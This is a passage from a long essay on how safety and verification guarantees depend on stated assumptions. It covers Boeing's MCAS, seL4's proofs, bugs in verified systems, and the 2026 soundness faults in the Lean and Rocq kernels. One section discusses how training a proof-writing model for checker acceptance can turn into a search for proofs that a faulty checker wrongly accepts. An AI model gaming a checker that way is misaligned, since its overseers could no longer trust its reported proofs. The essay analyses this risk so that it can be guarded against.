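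After the second crash, China, Britain, Australia and many other countries grounded the MAX within two days. The FAA said on 12 March that its data provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the MAX the next day, after Boeing showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. A part from the wreckage also showed that the flaps had been retracted, as they must be for MCAS to act. In effect, the FAA waited for evidence that the crashes were connected before grounding the aircraft, while other regulators wanted a connection ruled out before it flew again.

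### An owner, a threshold and an agreed response

The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA make sure it knows all of a manufacturer's design assumptions and consider ways to feed later changes back into the safety assessment. One way to do this is to give each important assumption an owner, a measurable sign that it is failing, a threshold, and an action that everyone has agreed to take if the sign crosses the threshold. With the benefit of hindsight, the entries for MCAS might have looked like this:

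| Assumption | Owner | Sign of failure | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots correct a false activation within four seconds | Chief test pilot | Reaction times in a simulator with every alarm active | One crew takes over ten seconds | Raise the hazard rating and add a second sensor |
| MCAS moves the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees | Lead flight-control engineer | A proposal to change the limit | Any increase | Redo the hazard analysis before approving the change |
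| False activations in service are rare, and crews recover | Head of fleet safety | Flight data showing a false activation | One recovery, or one crash | Warn all airlines after a recovery; ground the fleet after a crash |

The owner needs the authority to carry out the action, or the entry will record a concern without ensuring that anyone can act on it. Agreeing on the action in advance matters because grounding a fleet is expensive, and people deciding after a crash will be tempted to treat the crash as a one-off. A manufacturer might reasonably argue for looser thresholds than the strict ones in the table, but it would have to do so before knowing which aircraft or deadlines they would affect.

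The second entry takes the least effort because it needs no data from operation. An increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees would automatically have reopened the hazard analysis, even if no one thought the change was important.

### Updating a safety case in operation

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, uses a similar idea called a safety performance indicator. This is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as accidents, while leading indicators count earlier signs of trouble, such as how often a car's vision software identifies objects with low confidence.

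A dynamic safety case is one that engineers update as evidence comes in from operation. Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the term in 2015. An ordinary safety case describes what the engineers believed when they wrote it, and some ordinary cases also limit how long they remain valid.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show how such an update can work. Their example is software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief that it is true, disbelief, and uncertainty due to a lack of evidence. With r observations for the claim and s against it, they are:

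belief = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In testing, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106. This gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Once the software is running, a monitor examines ten video frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the software misses at least half of the nearby cones.

Suppose that two of the next ten frames are violations. The update has two steps:

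1. Add the new evidence to the old. There are now 2,342 observations for the claim and 108 against, so belief is still about 0.955.
2. Apply a penalty for the violations, by moving some of the belief to disbelief in proportion to the monitor's own disbelief. With eight good frames and two bad ones, the monitor's disbelief is 2 / 12, or about 0.17. If the penalty moves that share, belief in the claim falls to about 0.80 and disbelief rises to about 0.20.

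A standard Bayesian update would stop after the first step, and the two bad frames would barely lower confidence after more than 2,000 earlier successes. Herd and Heinemann add the penalty so that a violation gets a prompt response. Confidence then recovers slowly, and in this example it would take almost 9,000 good frames to return to its original level. Herd and Heinemann also add some uncertainty to the test result at the start, however, which would speed up the recovery.

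The result depends on how engineers group the frames, so it should not be read as an 80% probability that the claim is true. If the monitor examined 100 frames at a time and found the same two violations among them, belief would fall only to about 0.94. The number is more useful as an alarm, and engineers would have to choose the group size and the threshold together. Herd and Heinemann suggest responses such as adding human oversight, avoiding certain situations or retraining the software. They also suggest acting only when a drop persists, so that the system does not keep switching. Waiting is sensible for traffic cones, but would be dangerous if a single violation could be fatal.

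The monitor also needs the cones' true positions, which a simulator can provide but a car on the road usually can't. The Lion Air captain's incomplete report caused a similar problem. An indicator that relied on pilots' reports to count uses of the cutout switches would have missed the most important one.

### When the first failure is a catastrophe

One objection to thresholds is that they may trigger action too late. If the first sign that an assumption is false is a crash that kills 189 people, a rule that grounds the fleet after one crash cannot save them. It could still have saved the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight, but for some systems even one failure is unacceptable.

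The usual reply is to set thresholds on leading indicators, and the MAX had several such indicators. The slow reaction in the simulator came almost six years before the first crash, the engineers' questions more than two years before, and the recovery on the previous flight one day before. If only a small share of false activations end in a crash, there should usually be many recoveries before the first crash, and each is a chance to find the fault. If a large share do, tests with realistic alarms should reveal this quickly without putting passengers at risk.

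This reply works only if there are early signs and someone knows to look for them. Boeing would have measured reaction times with every alarm active only if it had first realised that the alarms mattered. Some failures have no early signs. If a collider could trigger vacuum decay, for example, there would be no smaller decays to count beforehand. A threshold doesn't help in such cases, so the safety argument has to be strong enough before the system starts.

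Where there might be little warning, it is safer to make the design depend less on the assumption. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the NTSB wanted Boeing to reduce the harm that could result when pilots did not act as the company had assumed. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated MCAS commands as the second. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to stop pushing the nose down repeatedly. One bad sensor should no longer be able to start the sequence that killed 346 people, even if the pilots take more than ten seconds to work out what is happening.

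## Proved software that failed outside its proof

Programmers usually check software by running a sample of cases, much as Boeing tested its assumption about pilots in a simulator. A mathematical proof can cover every case. For example, a function that returns the larger of two 64-bit numbers has more than 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, too many to test, but a proof needs only two cases: the first number is at least as large as the second, or it is smaller. Programmers write such proofs with a proof assistant, a program that checks that each step follows from the ones before.

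A proof shows only that code meets its specification. Suppose a function is meant to return the larger of two 64-bit numbers, but its specification requires only a result at least as large as both. A function that always returns the largest 64-bit number could be correctly proved to meet this specification, but it would be useless. The specification should also have required the result to equal one of the inputs.

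### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code, about 10,000 lines, does exactly what its specification describes. seL4's developers have since proved, for some versions, that the compiler's output behaves in the same way as the C code. They have also proved that the kernel prevents programs from changing or learning each other's data without permission.

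The developers publish what these proofs take for granted. The main assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* are:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on Arm processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel in the right state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
- No device that can write directly to memory, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel.
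- The model of the hardware includes every channel through which secrets could leak. The developers add, "We know this not to be the case", because a program can learn things from how long operations take.

The developers think these assumptions are much more likely to fail than the proof assistant, although faults were found in two other proof assistants, Lean and Rocq, in 2026.

Their own records support this. In more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a place where the proved code departs from its specification. In that time, the developers found small defects in the boot code and in their assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. The records do not show that the kernel always does what its users want, because behaviour the specification allows does not count as a defect. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that the reference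 manual describes in English what programmers can expect from each kernel function, but nobody has proved that the formal specification guarantees all of it.

### Spectre and the missing clock

The assumption about timing failed most publicly. To save time, a modern processor starts on instructions before it is certain that the program will need them. If the prediction turns out to be wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of attack that recover secrets from such traces. A simple version of Spectre has four steps:

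1. A program checks whether a requested position lies inside a table. Earlier requests have led the processor to predict that it will, so it goes ahead and reads a secret byte from beyond the end of the table.
2. The value of that byte determines which of 256 blocks of memory the processor loads next, and that block enters the cache.
3. The check fails and the processor discards the byte, but the block stays in the cache.
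4. The attacker reads all 256 blocks and times each one. The block that loads fastest reveals the byte.

Heiser and Yarom stress in *Insecure by design* (2018) that the processors were working as their makers intended. Programmers rely on a description of the processor called the instruction-set architecture, which defines what each instruction does but deliberately leaves out how long it takes. Proofs about software generally used the same kind of description, so they also left out timing.

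None of this made seL4's proofs wrong. *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013) had already excluded fine-grained hardware timing from the confidentiality proof. Users who read that exclusion had fair warning that the proof did not rule out every leak.

The developers first responded with patches. In April, seL4 (2018) released a version that defended against Meltdown on Intel-type processors by separating the kernel's memory more strictly from that of other programs. The same release protected the kernel against Spectre by default, but users had to turn on further options to protect programs from each other. Heiser, one of seL4's creators, called such patches workarounds for broken hardware on the seL4 mailing list (2020) and added that "verification has to assume sane behaviour of the hardware".

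Heiser's group has also worked on a more general solution, time protection. The kernel gives each program its own part of the larger caches. When the processor switches programs, the kernel clears the smaller caches, then waits until a fixed time before starting the next program, so that the time spent clearing them reveals nothing. Sison reports that the Intel-type and Arm processors the group tested had no way to clear some of their hidden state, so the kernel could not close every leak. The group and ETH Zürich have since developed a processor with the missing features.

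The proof that time protection works was still unfinished in September 2026. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) describes the original plan to extend the kernel's formal model with a record of every memory address the kernel touches. Many existing proofs relied on the model staying as it was, and the change left more than 680 breakages in them even after the team had repaired others. Sison considered this too many. Leaving timing out of the original model had made the early proofs easier, but it made adding timing later laborious.

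### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

seL4's developers knew that their proofs left out timing. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for failed assumptions that developers had not noticed. They studied three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each follows a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent when messages go astray or servers crash. The developers had proved that their programs followed these protocols correctly.

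For more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation, looking for assumptions that might be false. They tested the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered messages, interrupted writes to disk and produced false error reports. They also checked whether bugs in one system, or in unverified systems, occurred in the others.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three systems, including Chapar and Verdi. Eleven were in the code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk, and nine of these could make a server crash or hang. Chapar's protocol assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a method of communication that can lose or repeat messages, so a repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data. Verdi erased its old backup before safely writing the new one,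 so a crash in between lost data. A user could also insert an extra command into a request to Verdi by including a line break.

One of the eleven failures occurred while proved code was running. If a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server had to build a list of the missed requests, and the function that built the list ran out of memory. The proof covered the list the function should return, but not the memory needed to build it.

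Two more bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. The server did so anyway, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug. In one of Chapar's example programs, a check meant to detect inconsistent data repeated a condition the program had just tested, so it could never fail.

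The last three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's package included a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed as soon as it started. The tool that ran it stopped reading the output before the crash message and reported that verification had succeeded. Together, these two bugs let any program pass verification, even an incorrect one. The third bug made a verifier report no errors if the user interrupted it.

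None of the 16 bugs was in the proved protocols. Fonseca and colleagues also examined a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were larger and had more features and far more users. But the researchers had specifically searched the verified systems for protocol bugs, so finding none is good evidence that the proofs worked.

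The finding that the bugs lay at the edges of the proofs is less certain, because the study did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier. It therefore could not show that those parts were safer than the connecting code. It does show that bugs in a few hundred lines of connecting code can break a guarantee that took years to prove.

### A compiler and a compression program

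An earlier test of a verified compiler had a similar result. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and CompCert's developers had proved that its translation preserves the meaning of C programs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translated versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the others', the compiler that produced it was probably wrong.

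"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs found in 11 compilers over three years. Six were in CompCert's front end, an unproved part that prepares the source code, and made CompCert produce incorrect programs without warning. Two more came from its formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number. As a result, CompCert could generate an invalid instruction, which the next tool in the chain rejected.

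Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of computing time and found no bugs in its proved middle stages. The same method found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, so it could detect bugs of this kind.

In April 2026, a tester checked lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in the programming language Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the tester removed the proofs and documentation so that an AI agent looking for bugs would not assume the code was flawless and give up. The agent then ran the program about 105 million times on varied and often malformed inputs.

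It found two bugs, both outside the proofs. The first was in the part of lean-zip that opens archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file could be marked as containing several exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. To reserve memory for a block of data, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size. If the requested size is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum is too large to store and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them, which can corrupt other memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

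The bugs were connected because the unproved archive code passed the false size from the file to the runtime without checking it. Checking the size there would have prevented the crash and blocked this route to the runtime bug, but other Lean programs would still have been exposed to that bug. The compression theorem did not rule out the crash, because an attacker's file need not be one that lean-zip compressed.

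The 105 million runs found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is partly because Lean is designed to prevent many such errors, even in programs that nobody has proved correct. The test is therefore weaker evidence for the proofs than the Csmith study, which checked for crashes and also compared the compilers' results.

### Writing down the trusted base and shrinking it

All these bugs were in the trusted base, which includes the specification, the verification tools and any unproved code the system needs. *SoK: ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026) points out that two proofs of similar programs can have very different trusted bases. A buyer therefore learns little from being told that both programs are "verified".

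The first step is therefore to write down the trusted base. *Pre-QED* (2026) does so for a system that generates proofs about software libraries. Reviewers hardly need to read the proofs, which typically run to about 600,000 lines, but they must examine the exact theorems and the harness, a small program that defines how the library is used. They must also trust the proof checker and the computer that runs it. The proof covers only the calls that the harness makes, so a program that uses the library differently gets no guarantee.

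Developers can then remove assumptions from the list. *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* assumed that the compiler was correct. The kernel's developers later used automatic tools to prove that the compiler's output matched the C code, so on the versions that support this, they have to trust those tools instead of the compiler. A compiler error now reaches the kernel only if the tools miss it. CompCert's main developer responded to the bugs Csmith found by extending the proof to more of the front end.

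A developer can also avoid the unproved parts. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes reactor safety software whose engineers use CompCert but strictly avoid its unproved extensions. Avoiding them is a shaping action in Dewar's sense because it makes the assumption of a correct compiler more likely to hold.

Proofs can also remove hardware designs from the trusted base. *Granite* (2026) presents a proof that a processor design follows a precise description of what its instructions do and what information they may leak. Users then have to trust the description, which is about 700 lines long, instead of the circuit design. No proof can remove the need to trust the physical hardware, because a cosmic ray can still flip a bit in memory and a factory can make a faulty chip.

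### Testing at the edges

Whatever remains on the list needs testing. Fonseca and colleagues tested the connecting code separately from the proved program, under network and disk faults that the proofs assumed would not happen. To test specifications, they disabled parts of a program and checked whether verification failed, as it should. To test the tools, they created conditions under which verification ought to fail. The tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs, but the researchers designed them after finding the bugs, so that figure overstates how well the tests work.

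As an invented example, suppose an insulin pump uses seL4 to keep its dosing program separate from the program that communicates with a phone. The dosing program accepts instructions only if they carry a secret key. Its makers might test five of their assumptions as follows:

| Assumption | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The boot code starts the kernel in the right state | Copy the memory after start-up on the real device and compare it with the expected state | Unusual start-ups, such as after a brief power cut |
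| The radio chip cannot overwrite the kernel | Program the chip to try, and check that the hardware blocks it | Other devices, or later changes to the settings |
| The key does not leak through timing | Run a program that tries to recover the key by timing its own memory use | Leaks that the testers did not think of |
| The kernel does what its manual describes | Have someone who has not read the specification write tests from the manual | Combinations of calls that nobody tried |
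| The verifier rejects incorrect code | Add errors to the code and check that the proof fails | Kinds of error that nobody added |

A failed test should lead to a change in the pump. For instance, if the radio chip can overwrite the kernel, the makers could choose a chip that cannot write directly to memory. A pass is less conclusive than a failure, especially for the timing test, because an attacker may find a better method than the testers did.

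### How much a proof protects

seL4, CompCert and the three distributed systems support an optimistic reading, which is that proof eliminated the errors it was meant to eliminate. Fonseca and colleagues explain this by redundancy. A proved part can fail only if the programmer makes a mistake in the code and there is also a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier.

The pessimistic reading is that users need the whole system to work, and developers often prove only a small part of it. Of the 555 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues counted in unverified distributed systems, 12, or about 2%, were in the protocols. Most were in data storage and management tools. Proving only the protocols would have prevented few of the reported bugs, though perhaps some of the hardest to find by testing. An attacker can also ignore the proved part and look for weaknesses in the rest.

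Developers have proved so little partly because proofs take so much work. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, put the effort at about 31 person-years for seL4 and 250 for the protection software at Sizewell B. AI is now greatly reducing that effort, as lean-zip shows, so developers can extend proofs to parts they used to leave out, such as archive readers and connecting code.

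Making proofs easier to produce does not ensure that the specification is right. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that if designers trust the wrong part of a system and write that mistake into the specification, a proof will confirm that the software contains the mistake. When a proof fails shortly before a release, designers may also be tempted to weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. The paper recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully as changes to the code.

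The redundancy that Fonseca and colleagues describe also disappears if the same misunderstanding affects both the code and the specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports such a case in security software that AI agents wrote and proved. FrodoKEM, an encryption method, comes in several sizes, and one routine packed two bits of the message into each number, which was correct only for the smallest size. The specification contained the same mistake, so every proof succeeded. The larger sizes failed tests against known correct outputs, which revealed the error.

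## The 2026 faults in the Lean and Rocq proof checkers

The developers of seL4, CompCert and lean-zip all trusted a proof assistant to reject any proof that contains a mistake. In most proof assistants, a small program called the kernel checks each proof and accepts or rejects it. (This kind of kernel is unrelated to operating-system kernels such as seL4.) In 2026, people working with AI models found faults in the kernels of two widely used proof assistants, Rocq and Lean. Several of the faults in Lean allowed it to accept a proof of any statement, even a false one.

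A mathematician or an AI model usually writes part of a proof, and Lean's search tools fill in gaps. The kernel then checks the complete proof against the rules of Lean's logic, regardless of who or what produced it, so a mistake in a search tool is mostly harmless. For example, Lean's September release notes (2026) list a bug that made one tool produce invalid proofs about integers. The kernel rejected those proofs, so the bug wasted users' time but did not establish anything false.

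Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, explains that a proof assistant replaces the question of whether a proof is correct with two smaller ones: whether the formal statement means what people intend, and whether the kernel accepted the proof. Someone satisfied on both points can trust a million-line proof without reading it. But the kernel's soundness is then a load-bearing assumption, in Dewar's sense, for every theorem it has checked.

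### Why one fault is enough

Most bugs spoil some of a program's results and leave the rest alone. A soundness fault in a kernel can be much worse, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Imagine that a faulty kernel accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 5. It also accepts the ordinary proof that 2 + 2 is not 5. Someone can now prove that a certain reactor will never melt down:

1. Since 2 + 2 = 5, at least one of two things is true: 2 + 2 = 5, or the reactor will never melt down.
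2. But 2 + 2 is not 5.
3. So the reactor will never melt down.

Each step is valid logic, and the same steps would prove that the reactor will melt down tomorrow. People who look for soundness faults therefore try to prove False, a statement in Lean that should have no proof. From a proof of False, they can prove anything else in one more step.

A proof that the faulty kernel accepted without triggering the fault is as good as it was before, and a corrected kernel will accept it again. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that a kernel's correctness is the same kind of claim as any other program's safety. A single bad input disproves it, but no number of good results can prove it.

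### From Rocq to the Collatz conjecture

By March 2026, people working with Anthropic's model Claude had found seven faults in the kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant that CompCert's developers used to write their proof.

Patrick Hulin found a soundness fault in Lean with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. Lean lets programmers define an object while hiding its value from the rest of a proof. The kernel checked ordinary definitions and theorems for undefined variables but did not do the same for these hidden values. To exploit the fault, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

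On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians had failed to settle the conjecture in nearly a century.

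Kumar's file did not settle it either, because the file exploited another fault in Lean's kernel, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, who had also tested lean-zip, reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day.

The fault was in how the kernel handled data types that refer to themselves. A programmer might define a family tree, for example, as a person together with a list of smaller family trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler form before checking it. The translation dropped some details that the simpler form did not need, so the kernel never checked them. The part of Lean that reads ordinary source code did check them, so only a program that sent definitions straight to the kernel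 could trigger the fault, and it is very unlikely that anyone did so by accident. De Moura describes the fault as a mistake in the kernel's code, not in the logic that the code implements.

### How one proof got past two checkers

Lean's developers had long advised users to check important proofs with a second kernel. A June 2026 presentation about Lean explains that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The best-known second kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, Rust.

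Kumar's false proof also passed a version of nanoda that was a week out of date. Nanoda checked the details that the official kernel skipped, but the old version had an unrelated fault. It lacked a check on expressions that extract one component from a larger object. Jeremy Chen had already reported this fault, and the current version no longer had it.

A fault in each of two checkers is not usually enough to get one false proof past both. Whatever exploits one checker's fault is still an error, so the other checker should reject the proof. The July fault was unusually easy to combine with others because the official kernel completely ignored part of the proof, and that part could hold whatever the old nanoda would wrongly accept. Lean's note on the fix warned that the same approach could work with other faults in a second checker, and urged anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update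 both checkers.

Kumar believes that the two faults coincided by chance, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that both faults were found in the same month because models had become good enough to find them. If so, a new model can be a common cause, making several checkers vulnerable at once even when their faults are unrelated.

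De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since it took two distinct bugs to defeat it. That is true for honest mistakes, but it is less reassuring if someone is looking for an invalid proof that both checkers will accept.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate searches

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the mistaken proofs that people submit in good faith. If their faults are unrelated, both will accept about one in 100 million. If 1% of each checker's wrong acceptances come from a fault they share, both will accept about one in a million, which is still about 100 times fewer than one checker would accept alone.

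Now suppose a capable searcher, human or AI, wants to prove something false. The risk then depends on whether there is a fault to find, rather than on how rarely honest mistakes trigger one, because the searcher will trigger it on purpose. Say there is a 30% chance that each checker currently has a fault within the searcher's reach, and that one proof can exploit both faults in a third of the cases where both exist. The searcher succeeds 30% of the time against one checker and 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3) against two. The second checker reduces the risk by a factor of ten, but 3% is still 30,000 times the one-in-a-million chance of an accident.

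Breitner's suggestion about timing would slightly improve the searcher's chances. Suppose a new model is available half the time, and the chance of finding a fault in each checker is 50% then and 10% otherwise. The average is still 30%, but the chance of finding faults in both rises from 9% to 13%, and the chance of success from 3% to just over 4%.

If fast repairs cut the chance of a findable fault in each checker threefold, from 30% to 10%, the chance of defeating both falls ninefold, from 3% to about 0.3%. This benefit depends on users installing the updates. The Collatz file got past nanoda only because that copy was a week old.

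Training an AI model to write proofs falls between the two situations. Suppose a model submits a million mistaken proofs during training and receives a reward whenever the checker accepts one. With the first set of invented numbers, a single checker would wrongly accept about 100 of them. If two checkers with unrelated faults were used, the chance of even one proof getting past both would be about 1%. But each reward makes the model more likely to produce similar proofs, so training can turn into a search for proofs that the checker wrongly accepts. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recommends using the strictest available checking wherever acceptance earns a reward. It cites an older bug in which one of Lean's commands could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel's ordinary checks.

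Guarding against AI agents that exploit bugs in proof checkers is so far a precaution. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked, only publicity stunts made to look as if one had. But the possibility matters for proposals in which people would trust a small verifier instead of the AI that wrote the proof.

### The faults of August

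The July faults led to a much closer examination of Lean's kernel. The release of 10 August fixed three more soundness faults and one possible fault, and added precautionary checks. Then Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False, which Lean's developers fixed on 21 August. An OpenAI agent turned one of the three into two exploits.

The table lists the two July faults and Selsam's three, each with a safeguard that it did not defeat. Comparator is a tool for checking proofs from people or programs the user does not trust, and Lean4Lean is a version of the official kernel rewritten in Lean.

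| Fixed | What the kernel did wrong | Safeguard the fault did not defeat |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Did not check hidden values for undefined variables | Comparator |
| 28 July | Skipped some details of data types that refer to themselves | Up-to-date nanoda |
| 21 August | Could give different answers about whether two expressions were equal, depending on what it had compared before | Nanoda |
| 21 August | Treated an expression as "not a proposition" when it could not tell | Lean4Lean, probably; nanoda had the same fault |
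| 21 August | Let a counter overflow, which could corrupt its memory | Nanoda and other kernels that do not use Lean's runtime |

Lean4Lean copied the fault of 28 July from the official kernel. Its description in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of checkers and tests, says it is "not really an independent implementation". Yet Lean4Lean seems not to have had the August fault, which nanoda shared even though its author wrote it separately. A checker's origins are therefore only a rough guide to which faults it will have.

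Independent checkers can also fail together if they share a component. The August release required a newer version of GMP, a library for calculating with very large numbers, because bugs in older versions could cause Lean to produce wrong results. Two kernels by different authors would both inherit those bugs if they used an old version of the library.

All three of Selsam's faults required deliberately constructed input. According to the September release notes, they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, not to those who only use Lean on their own work. In September, the security company Trail of Bits also described a false proof that exploited a bug outside the kernel, in Lean's text handling (*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026).

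### Better checking, and proofs about checkers

With Comparator, the user states a theorem in one file, and another person or an AI supplies the proof in a second file. Comparator runs the second file in a sandbox, which limits what it can do to the rest of the computer. It then exports the proof as plain data, confirms that it proves the user's statement from permitted axioms, and has a kernel check it again. The fault of 22 July could not defeat Comparator, because the malicious program never ran alongside the kernel that did the final check, but the fault of 28 July could, because it survived the export.

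Comparator's documentation lists what its guarantee assumes, including that the sandbox works and that Lean's kernel is correct. If the user turns on the nanoda kernel, the second assumption weakens to "Lean's kernel or nanoda is correct". In late July, both kernels were faulty for a user with a week-old copy of nanoda, so even the weaker assumption was false, although the faults were unrelated.

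The Lean Kernel Arena lets anyone submit a checker and see how it handles valid and invalid proofs. By December it had 36 checkers. One test, "nested-unused-param", comes from the Collatz case. Of the 19 programs in the test's results, 15 reject the false proof, and an official version from before the fix accepts it. Another test, "nat-rec-rules", contains a false proof that nanoda once accepted. It targets checkers whose check of imported rules can never fail because it compares the rules with themselves instead of with the correct ones.

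Lean4Lean rejects all 97 of the Arena's invalid proofs and accepts 143 of 150 valid ones. Rejecting the other seven does not count against its soundness. Its perfect score on invalid proofs is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the tests come from known faults. The 36 checkers are also not all independent, since several of the others seem, from their names, to be related to nanoda.

Another response is to make the kernel do less. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, the proof assistant used for seL4's proofs, responded to the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but his question is fair. Lean's kernel contains intricate code for data types that refer to themselves, while Isabelle constructs such types outside its kernel from simpler rules, so the kernel can still reject the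 result if the outside code makes a mistake. Lean's developers have since begun simplifying their logic to make checkers easier to write.

Breitner thinks the real solution is a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and wrote one called con-leche. Lean4Lean's developers are also working on proofs about Lean's logic. A proof about a checker could rule out missing checks like the two from July for every possible input, not only for known tests. But users would still have to trust whatever checks that proof, probably another proof checker, and the compiler that turns the checker into a running program. Kurt Gödel also proved that no consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so a full proof that Lean never accepts False has to assume something beyond Lean's own rules.

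### Rechecking the mathematics

If an existing proof had relied on one of these faults, a corrected kernel would reject it. Rechecking old proofs can therefore show whether anyone exploited a fault before it was discovered. The Arena makes this routine for Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Lean4Lean, which now rejects the false proof from the Collatz case, accepts all of Mathlib in about 40 minutes.

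The largest test so far came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines, which computers could check but nobody could have read in a day. It uses Lean 4.33.1, which already included the August fixes.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported the first results that evening. Lean's kernel had rechecked and accepted all 175,187 files. Lean4Lean had also accepted every file, and nanoda and con-leche had accepted the full exported proof, nanoda in less than half an hour. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled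 the library, two tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and several more checkers had accepted it, including another with a proof of its own correctness. A false proof could have passed all of these checks only by exploiting a fault in every one of them. That is far harder than what the Collatz file did, and nothing suggests that it happened.

J. L. Nielsen objected that a condition with a geometrical name inside the proof was defined to be always true, and argued that the proof was therefore empty. Schiller confirmed that the condition was always true but disagreed that this made the proof empty. A sound kernel guarantees the final statement, whether or not the intermediate steps mean what their names suggest. A condition that is always true also can't introduce a false assumption, because nothing new follows from it.

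Schiller traced almost 1.5 million definitions and theorems that the result depends on, without locating the main mathematical idea. In late November, Schiller described the proof as "accepted by the Lean 4.33.1 kernel, not understood". A mathematician who worked out the main idea could confirm the theorem without relying on any checker.

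## Cryptography when a hardness assumption breaks

Cryptographers also write proofs, and independent proof checkers can confirm the reasoning in them. But most proofs about encryption rely on a hardness assumption, an unproved claim that a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from their product. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on this difficulty.

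A fast method for solving a problem assumed to be hard threatens every system that relies on that assumption at the same time, whereas relief valves stick one at a time.

### Proof by reduction

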